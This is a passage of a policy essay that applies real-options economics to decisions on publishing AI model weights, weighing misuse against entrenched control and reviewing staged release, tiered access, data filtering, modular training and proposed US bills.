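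In Pindyck's example, ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs $2 billion, and each ton already in the environment does $20 of harm a year. Under an ordinary calculation, the government should act at once because the harm exceeds the $16 threshold. Uncertainty raises the threshold to $32, so the government should wait. The option to adopt the policy later is worth $0.78 billion.

The table below applies the formula to an imaginary government that could prevent one dangerous open release a year, forever, at a cost of 1,000. Each figure is the yearly harm per released model at which the restriction becomes worthwhile, assuming a 4 per cent discount rate.

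| Recovery rate λ | No uncertainty | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.6 | 43.2 | 80.6 |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 |

If the harm from a release fades at 0.05 a year instead of 0.5, the threshold is six times lower. Raising volatility from zero to 0.4 changes the threshold less. So in this model, how long the harm lasts affects the threshold more than how uncertain the harm is, at least across the ranges shown.

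Economists disagree about whether uncertainty always favours delay. In Pindyck's model it does, even if the pollution never disappears. He reasons that adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while a short delay adds only that period's emissions. But Saphores and Carr found that a government should cut emissions immediately if it is uncertain enough about how the amount of pollution will change. They assume that harm rises more than proportionally with the amount, so a wider range of possible amounts raises the average harm. In one version of their model, the expected harm grows without limit as the uncertainty approaches a certain level.

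Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, also conclude that long-lasting greenhouse gases affect the best rate of emissions more than unrecoverable investment does, though they acknowledge that this is somewhat at odds with earlier findings. Their model includes a catastrophe that becomes more likely as the gases accumulate, but nobody in it can act on new information. Their result therefore concerns the danger of a permanent catastrophe and does not estimate the value of waiting to learn. It is still relevant to engineered pathogens, which might give little warning.

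### Fitting the theory to AI

A government deciding whether to limit open releases resembles Pindyck's government fairly closely. Each dangerous release adds to the stock of models in circulation, and λ is the rate at which their harm fades. The risk of entrenched control belongs in k, the cost of the restriction. If the restriction would cost 500 in lost research and trade, and has a 5 per cent chance of causing entrenchment with a loss of 10,000, the expected loss from entrenchment is another 500, which doubles both k and the threshold.

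In the formula, therefore, lasting harm from a release lowers the threshold for restriction, and the danger of lasting control raises it. With the figures in the table, a model whose harm fades at a rate of 0.05 justifies restriction sooner than one whose harm fades at 0.5, unless the risk of entrenchment makes the loss from restricting it more than six times as large.

A developer deciding whether to release one model is in a different position, because publishing the weights is the only irreversible act. The decision resembles a company's choice of when to build a factory it couldn't resell, and the same mathematics applies. If the value of the benefits has a volatility of 0.2 and no trend, and the harm is fixed, the developer should wait until the benefits are worth twice the harm.

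Option value arguments support whichever course the analyst treats as waiting. An analyst who takes open release as the baseline will find reasons for the government to delay a restriction, while one who starts from a closed model will find reasons for the developer to delay a release. Analysts can avoid this bias only by working out what becomes harder to reverse under each course.

The comparison with pollution also fails in some ways that matter.

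The most obvious problem is that a developer that waits cannot stop its rivals from publishing, whereas Pindyck's government stops the emissions when it adopts its policy. If a rival publishes a similar model, the developer can still publish its own but can no longer keep the capability out of circulation.

The theory also assumes a single planner who wants what is best for everyone. A ministry may gain power by restricting open models, and a company earns money by keeping its model closed, so both have a reason to describe continued delay as prudence. The formula does not distinguish between a government that is waiting for evidence and one that has stopped looking for it.

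Political control is a harder case, because Pindyck's planner never loses the power to act. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) examines when a costly response comes too late to be useful, using the spread of Asian carp north from the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes. One threshold marks when the damage becomes irreversible, and another marks when the response becomes worth its unrecoverable cost. People can avoid the permanent damage if the response becomes worthwhile before the damage is irreversible. Otherwise, the damage is inevitable even if everyone correctly follows the rule of waiting until the response is worth its cost.

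The same could happen with a dominant AI supplier. A government might find that breaking up the supplier is worth the disruption only once the supplier runs 60 per cent of public services. If the government loses the practical power to break it up at 50 per cent, waiting until 60 per cent guarantees that the supplier will become entrenched.

Finally, harm in Pindyck's model changes gradually, so a short delay adds only a little pollution. A single release of model weights could add more danger at once than all the releases of the previous year. If a government expects such a release soon, even a short delay in restricting it could lead to serious harm.

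### A two-period calculation

A simpler calculation can treat the two errors equally. In this invented case, two possibilities are equally likely. Either the model is dangerous and publishing it would cause 100 units of harm, or it is safe enough to publish and restricting it permanently would entrench control, also causing 100 units of harm. Committing to either course now, before anyone knows which is true, has an expected harm of 50 units.

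The decision-maker can also keep the model closed for one period. This costs 5 in lost use and reveals which possibility is true, but it carries two risks. If the model is dangerous, there is a probability a that the weights escape before the period ends. If restriction is the mistake, there is a probability b that control becomes entrenched before anyone can lift the restriction. The expected cost of waiting is then

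5 + (½ × a × 100) + (½ × b × 100)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the loss from waiting is 5 + 10 + 5 = 20, much less than the loss from committing. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the loss from waiting rises to 5 + 30 + 20 = 55, and committing to either option is better. In this symmetrical case, waiting is best only if a and b add up to less than 0.9.

The general condition needs four more symbols. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, R the loss from a mistaken release, C the loss from a mistaken restriction and w the cost of waiting. Waiting is best if

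w + p × a × R + (1 − p) × b × C

is less than both p × R, the expected cost of releasing now, and (1 − p) × C, the expected cost of restricting for good.

The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Case | Release now | Restrict for good | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| First case, but entrenched control is ten times as bad | 50 | 500 | 65 |
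| First case, but a mistaken release is ten times as bad | 500 | 50 | 110 |
| First case, but the evidence is right only 80 per cent of the time | 50 | 50 | 37 |

The third and fourth rows show why two careful people might both refuse to wait. Someone who thinks entrenched control would be ten times as bad as a dangerous release won't accept even a 10 per cent chance of it, and would publish now. Someone with the opposite ranking would restrict at once, because the benefit of keeping release possible is too small to justify a temporary hold. With these values of a and b, waiting is best if entrenched control is less than seven times as bad as a mistaken release, and a mistaken release is less than four times as bad as entrenched control.

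Hold on to the fourth row for a moment, though, because it flatters permanent restriction.

This comparison counts the risk of escape only against waiting, but thieves and leakers can also take weights that a developer never intends to publish. If permanent restriction carries the same risk, its loss in that row rises from 50 to 150. Waiting, at 110, is then the better choice, and the limit of four times no longer applies.

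With this correction, a high chance of theft no longer favors permanent restriction over temporary restriction, since a thief could take the weights either way. It does give reason to doubt that withholding the model achieves much, which strengthens the case for releasing it. In the second row, the losses with the correction are 80 for permanent restriction, 55 for waiting and 50 for release.

The value of waiting also depends on how good the evidence is. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, waiting is better than committing as long as the evidence points to the right decision at least 65 per cent of the time, so a developer whose tests are little better than guesswork gains nothing from running them for another year.

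### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The calculation assumes that keeping a model closed reveals whether it is dangerous. Economists who have modelled the adoption of risky technologies reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about this.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns simply because time passes. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

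Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. Under their rule for updating beliefs, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

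Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people should adopt a better technology more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, and rapid growth puts so much of the total benefit in the distant future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. They also find that companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

Their model supports caution about release, but it leaves out most of the dangers of restriction. In the model, the only harm from slow adoption is some lost output. No one gains power by deciding which industries may use the technology, and no foreign rival adopts it first. Forty years of gradual adoption would look much less attractive if a few companies or officials controlled access throughout.

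In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice. He calls the alternative, in which evidence arrives without real use, "lab learning."

An invented example in his framework shows how learning changes the decision. In each of two periods, full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, full use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If full use reveals any harm and people can then stop, it is worth trying as long as the chance is below about 39 per cent. The trial may cause a loss in the first period, but people learn from it whether it is safe to continue in the second.

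If people can't stop once they have started, but can learn by doing, the best first step is partial use. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent should begin with about 69 per cent of full use instead of all of it. Someone who puts it at 28 per cent should begin with about 42 per cent instead of never starting.

A developer cannot meaningfully publish 42 per cent of a model's weights, but it can let millions of people use a closed model, watch what goes wrong, and switch it off. This allows much of the learning that Gans describes without an irreversible release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar order for regulators, who would first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. For open weights, the trial has to come before publication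 because the weights cannot be withdrawn afterwards.

Some things become clear only after a model's weights are published, such as how much outsiders can improve it with further training. But a developer can usually learn more by hosting the model, because hosting produces records of misuse, at least by people willing to let the developer see it.

Testing for entrenchment is harder. Gans points out that a laboratory can detect a system's direct effects but may miss how people change their behaviour in response. For example, a laboratory can measure whether a model helps with a virus, but not whether a tax office could still change suppliers after relying on one for eight years. People would learn that mostly by letting the dependence develop, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

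*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology and can never reduce that level later. The company learns both by raising the level and by waiting at the same level. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about the harm or gain more from success than society does.

They prove that a speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. The limit caps how far the company may go by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. The company is free to choose any pace below the cap. If a company that is unusually willing to take risks still goes slower than the cap, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its restraint. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommended a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on experiments.

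The adaptive speed limit is also provably the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep following. A regulator that announces a ten-year ban may want to abandon it after good news in the second year, and companies will expect this. A regulator that follows an adaptive limit doesn't have to bind itself in advance.

But in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, only the technology is irreversible. The regulator wants what society wants, and its power to set limits never expands into other kinds of power. They acknowledge that their results don't settle where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. For someone worried about entrenched control, who sets them is most of the problem. A speed limit that a president can adjust at will, using evidence that only the president sees, could fit the model and still help make that president impossible to remove.

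### Whether a closed model keeps the choice open

People who favour restriction often say that keeping a model closed preserves the option to release it later. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) formalises this claim. In each period, a firm either publishes its model irreversibly or keeps it closed, in which case it sells access and faces the same choice in the next period. This correctly describes the firm's options.

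The firm's options are narrower than society's. It matters to everyone else whether a later release would still do what an earlier one could have done, and whether a later decision to withhold would still keep the capability away from attackers. Both can stop being true even while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines how soon different people would get an equally useful model if a developer withheld its own. They might steal the withheld model, distil it, build their own or download a rival's. In his illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43, so withholding the model gives those attackers a head start.

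At these rates, about 85 per cent of the well-resourced attackers and 75 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after two years. The developer could still publish then, but mostly to people who already had a substitute. The main exceptions would be people with few other ways to get a model, including small hospitals and casual criminals, for whom Commey expects a release to have almost its full effect. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, withholding works much better.

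Commey also allows for lasting losses from closed access, including political capture. He compared permanent closed access with three kinds of release across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and closed access came out best in 18.3 per cent of them. That share fell from 25.8 per cent where the possible lasting loss from control was smallest to 12.7 per cent where it was largest. It was 7.7 per cent when he narrowed the ranges of his assumptions and 32.3 per cent when he widened them. He stresses that these percentages are not probabilities. No one has measured the main inputs, so his model is more useful for showing which estimates matter than for choosing a policy.

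The option to release can also disappear. A government may forbid publication, or shareholders may block it at a company whose business depends on selling access. And if a release is meant to prevent a monopoly, an old model may be of little use by the time the monopoly is obvious.

So the claim holds best for short waits meant to answer a definite question. Z.ai's two-week delay before it published GLM-5.3 is a reasonable example. If a and b are yearly chances of 0.2 and 0.1, and waiting also causes a loss of 5 a year, the two-period calculation gives a total loss of about 0.8 for a two-week wait. A developer that would otherwise be guessing could justify that delay if its tests raised the chance of a correct decision from 50 to 51 per cent.

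Longer waits are much harder to justify. With the same yearly risks and an answer certain to arrive at the end of the wait, the expected loss is 20 for one year and 37.5 for two, both less than the 50 from committing at the start. For three years it is 53, so the decision-maker would do better to choose then, even by tossing a coin.

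## Measures that keep both choices open

A developer or government that decides to wait still has to choose how, and a badly designed pause can bring on either error. Four questions help in judging a measure:

- Does it delay the publication of dangerous weights?
- Does it expire unless someone renews it?
- Who can reverse it?
- Does it give anyone lasting exclusive access?

Permanently withholding a model's weights would satisfy someone who checked only whether they had been published. The other questions are meant to identify restrictions that nobody can end.

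### Stages, delays and expiry dates

In a staged release, a developer gives increasingly large groups access to a model and can stop between stages. It might start with its own testers, then add some outside security firms and paying customers, and publish the weights last. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a short version of this. However, nothing requires the developer to continue, and one that sells access has a financial reason never to publish the weights.

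A developer can announce at launch that it will publish the weights after a fixed delay, say twelve months, so defenders know how long they have. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, about 6 per cent will still be vulnerable after a year. If they need five years to repair half, 87 per cent will be. A year's delay would therefore help much more with browsers than with old factory equipment, and it would do little to reduce biological risks.

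A developer that promises to release its weights on a set date could still change its mind before then. To make the promise harder to break, it could encrypt the weights, give copies to five institutions and divide the key among them so that any three can open the file. The institutions would publish the weights on the agreed date unless independent testers had found a danger.

Laws can have expiry dates too, but legislators often renew them. A restriction that runs for T years and has a chance ρ of renewal each time lasts T / (1 − ρ) years on average. A two-year restriction would last an average of four years with a 50 per cent chance of renewal and 20 years with a 90 per cent chance. The 20-year average corresponds to a recovery rate (λ) of about 0.05, the same as for past autocratic regimes. The Patriot Act's history suggests that a 90 per cent chance is plausible, so a good expiry clause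 also makes renewal difficult, for instance by requiring new evidence of danger or a larger majority each time.

### Sharing access

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing powerful capabilities among courts, legislatures and rival firms, which would work directly against exclusive access. If five independent bodies can all use a model, a ruler who wants sole use of it has to take it away from all five.

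If five bodies each hold their own copy of the model weights, nobody can cut them off, but every copy can leak. If each copy had a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10 per cent a year. If the bodies all use the developer's servers instead, the weights can leak from fewer places, but one government order could cut off all five. Using two or three hosts in different countries would be a reasonable compromise.

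The weights alone wouldn't be enough. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish making a model available from making it accessible, which also takes hardware, skill and documentation. They estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, cost at least $200,000. A parliament that received a much larger model without a budget or engineers would be unable to use it.

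The best-known programme of selective access is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The programme gave defenders time to prepare, but Anthropic chose the members and could remove them, so it wasn't shared control in the sense Davidson and colleagues mean.

### Testing before release

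OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might, and published it after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing models. This is a much better test than counting how often the finished model refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI set its own standard, and nobody outside the company supervised the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without reporting comparable tests.

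A legal requirement would bind all the developers in one country, but Anthropic said in its July statement that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Amodei thinks this may be possible, because preventing biological weapons made with AI is in China's interest too.

Who does the testing also matters. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors may hesitate to fail a model if its developer chooses and pays them.

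The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that federal plans depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist and will take years to develop. If Congress required certification before anyone could provide it, the rule would effectively ban developers from releasing weights. It would be safer to give testers a deadline, after which developers could release them unless the testers had found a specific danger.

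### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer may be able to publish a model with most of its abilities but without the most dangerous ones. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because that training is too easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200. It is harder to give a model dangerous abilities if the dangerous material was left out of its training data.

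O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They listed terms from technical papers on biology that could help with weapons, and their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in one phase of training to let harmless documents back in. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer to a dual-use biology question separately.

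The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text missing from their original training data. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. This result is encouraging, but the attack took only 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and a government could use far more computing power.

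Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant abstract, it answered well. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of such text prevented this, but supplying the text and training the model further defeated every defence they tried. They point out that an attacker who can find the right papers may not need the model much. The study's questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times the size of the models they studied.

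Later work suggests that developers can strengthen data filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a one-billion-parameter model's training data and periodically trained the model to predict such text badly. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that no earlier work had tested how durable this safeguard is in such models.

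Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps, so a developer that also wants a full version for vaccine researchers has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio with Anthropic, presents a method called GRAM that provides both versions from one training run. GRAM adds a module, a small group of extra neurons, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use everything it has learned to predict the text, but the training mostly updates the virology module, and the general weights are often frozen. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

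Researchers built a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, which can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject, and resisted an attacker's retraining about as well. When half of the training text had no subject labels, the method removed knowledge better than filtering did. The relative gap between the full and reduced versions widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the larger models still had more knowledge of a removed subject than the smaller ones.

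Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that nobody has tried the method on a frontier model, that the tests measured how well models predict text and not what they can do, and that some dangerous abilities may be inseparable from general knowledge. Hacking may be one of them, since a model that understands programs well can often find their flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also got its hacking skill from practice after the main training, so leaving some text out of the main training probably wouldn't have prevented it. The approach looks more promising for biology, where the harm lasts longest.

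Data filtering can also concentrate control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users the full one. If only the developer can decide who is trusted, it keeps exclusive control of the capabilities missing from the public model.

| Measure | Delays dangerous weights? | Expires? | Who can reverse it | Lasting exclusive access? |
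|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Until the last stage | Only if each stage has a date | The developer | Yes, if the developer stops early |
| Fixed delay | For its length | Yes | Whoever can extend it | Unlikely without extensions |
| Shared access | Unless someone leaks them | Not by itself | The hosts, or each holder of a copy | Much less likely |
| Mandatory testing | If the tests detect the danger | When testers report or miss a deadline | Regulators and courts | Yes, if the developer keeps using a model that failed |
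| Temporary legal limit | While it lasts | Unless renewed | The legislature | More likely with each renewal |
| Filtered or modular training | Publishes a less dangerous version instead | No | The developer, by releasing a full version | Yes, over the missing knowledge |

Combining a fixed delay with shared access and a testing deadline works better than any one of these measures alone. The delay ends automatically, and several bodies can use the model until then.

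### Two proposals for tiered access

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. National AI safety institutes would test models for particular threats, such as help with a pathogen, and set thresholds. Most models could still have open weights. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let verified researchers download it through an application process like those for genetic and health records from dbGaP in the United States or the UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can't get the weights.

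The comparison with health records is useful but makes the idea look better than it is. A leak from UK Biobank would hurt the people whose data it exposed, whereas one leaked copy of a model could end the restriction, as Meta found with LLaMA. Sandboxes are safer for the most dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without those models.

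Toh and Jain sort models into three tiers by who should use them. Models for learning have limited capability and can be open to anonymous users. Models for exploration, meant for research and business, require more registration and monitoring as they become more capable. Only vetted organisations can use frontier models. The weights of these models are never publicly downloadable, and the host records how each organisation uses them.

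They rate each model's capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides:

Tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

An agent that runs for long periods with authority to act for its owner would move towards the frontier tier, even if its capability alone would put it in a lower one. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body set the tiers, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet.

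Taking the highest of four ratings makes it hard for a developer to pass off a dangerous model as harmless. It also makes models more likely to be placed in too high a tier, because one mistaken rating is enough. If each rating had an independent 10 per cent chance of being too high, 34 per cent of models that belonged in the lowest tier would be placed above it. A small model that only adjusts a water company's pumps could be placed in the frontier tier because of its field, and nobody could publish it.

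The proposals differ most over frontier models. Özcan and colleagues would allow release if there is evidence of safety, while Toh and Jain rule out publication while a model is in the top tier. Neither proposal sets an end date for its restrictions. That matters more for Toh and Jain's, because their top tier covers models "at or near the frontier". If the boundary rises as the best models improve, an older model becomes publishable even if it can still help someone make a virus. If the boundary stays fixed, nearly every good model will eventually be above it and restricted to vetted organisations.

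Toh and Jain concede that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands and that some developers will publish anyway. The most useful combination would use Özcan and colleagues' threat-by-threat tests and Toh and Jain's independent body, and add a date on which each model drops a tier unless testers show that it is still dangerous.

### Three bills in Congress

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the American debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By early December, there were three proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

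Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. That act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, its July version combined independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power.

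A federal statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless it sets its own end date. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, put a three-year limit on a disputed provision that would have overridden state laws on AI development. Congress could limit blocking powers the same way. Each order might lapse after six months without new evidence, and the power itself after five years unless Congress votes to renew it.

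Developers can usually challenge a federal agency's decision in court, but by the time they win, the model may be obsolete. A fast appeal matters most under the MONITOR Act, which requires a regulator to approve every release, because the regulator can block a release by not replying. Approving a release automatically if the regulator hasn't replied within 90 days would prevent that, but an understaffed regulator might then let a dangerous model through. An independent panel that had to rule within a month would be a better remedy.

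Oversight is the weakest point of all three designs. The commerce secretary answers to the president, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the June order. A president could use a licensing office to reward obedient companies. Leaving state laws in place helps a little, because it preserves a second authority. Evaluators inside companies would help more if they also reported to Congress. Schiff (2026) wants monitors inside companies to be "truly independent" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

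A power to block releases also falls short if the developer can keep using the blocked model internally, because the developer would then have the exclusive access that the law should prevent. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for models to be examined before deployment "both internally and externally", which is the right scope. Developers may resist. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated would make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

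### How these measures fail

Officials may renew a temporary limit out of habit. A sign of this would be renewal documents that repeat the previous year's evidence and describe no test whose result could have ended the limit. Legislators can guard against this by stating at the start what finding would make them lift the limit.

Trusted-access programmes tend to favour insiders. Project Glasswing reasonably began with companies whose software billions of people use, but those companies could also protect their products before smaller competitors knew of similar flaws. One partner, Google, is also an investor in Anthropic. Signs that a programme has gone wrong would be a membership list that hardly changes, long waits for small applicants, and few repairs to software that members don't own. An outside body could check for these signs if the developer had to report whom it refused.

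A delay can also pass without any preparation because everyone assumes that someone else is doing it, especially when the work costs money and the danger is still hypothetical. Defenders should choose a measure on the first day, such as the share of hospitals that have installed a set of software fixes, and check it halfway through. If it has barely improved, a longer delay won't help unless someone also pays for the work.

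Finally, a rival may publish its weights first, and testing by a body such as AISI may find the same dangerous skill in the rival's model. After that, a developer protects very little by continuing to withhold its own weights. But it should check that the tests covered the particular skill that worried it, because a rival's model can match the developer's in programming and still be much weaker in virology.

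### A decision from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is no better at hacking than existing open models but contains more knowledge of virology than any of them. The developer's board must decide whether to publish the weights. All figures in this example are invented.

1. **Recovery.** The board applies the definitions of recovery set out earlier, with the same 20-year deadline for both errors.
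2. **Duration.** The board puts the chance that the model really helps with pathogens at 20 per cent. If it does, publishing it causes expected harm of 7 units a year, fading at 0.03. With a 4 per cent discount rate, that totals 7 / 0.07 = 100. Entrenched control would do the same harm for as long. Publishing would lower its probability by 2 percentage points, which is worth 2 units, and ordinary uses are worth another 8.
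3. **Links.** A dangerous release has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and one disaster in ten leads to entrenched control. This adds 3 units to the loss, making it 103.
4. **Timing.** Public agencies can still change AI suppliers within a year, so holding the weights for six months does little to entrench anyone.
5. **Option value.** Six months of independent tests would give the right answer 80 per cent of the time and cost a tenth of the benefits. The model would pass with a probability of 0.68, including a 0.04 chance that it was dangerous and passed anyway.
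6. **Measures.** The board compares three courses.

| Course | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 − (0.2 × 103) | −10.6 |
| Never publish | No benefit and no release | 0 |
| Test for six months, publish if it passes | (0.68 × 9) − (0.04 × 103) | 2.0 |

The board should hold the weights for six months and announce the publication date now. If the model passes, the board publishes the weights on that date. Only an outside panel with new evidence can extend the hold, and only once. During the hold, several universities, vaccine laboratories and public bodies use the model through more than one host. If the model fails, they keep that access, and the developer trains its next model with a removable virology module. The table leaves out theft. Publishing at once would be better than never publishing only if theft were more likely than not.

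These facts would change the recommendation:

| New fact | What the board should do |
|---|---|
| The chance of danger is below about 4 per cent | Publish now |
| The chance of danger is above about 28 per cent | Keep the weights closed and share hosted access |
| The tests are right less than 72 per cent of the time | Keep the weights closed until better tests exist |
| The model already has a removable virology module, and outside attackers can't restore the knowledge | Publish the reduced version now |
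| A rival publishes a model with the same virology skills | End the hold, since it no longer keeps those skills from attackers |

The six-month hold is still the best choice under a much darker view of entrenched control. Suppose a ruler backed by AI would fall at a rate of only 0.001 a year, and the board discounts the future at 0.1 per cent. The small protection that release gives is then worth 70 units instead of 2. Publishing now is worth 11.8 units, which is better than never publishing, but holding for six months to test first is worth 34.5. Letting the hold turn into permanent closure would lose 34.5 units instead of 2.
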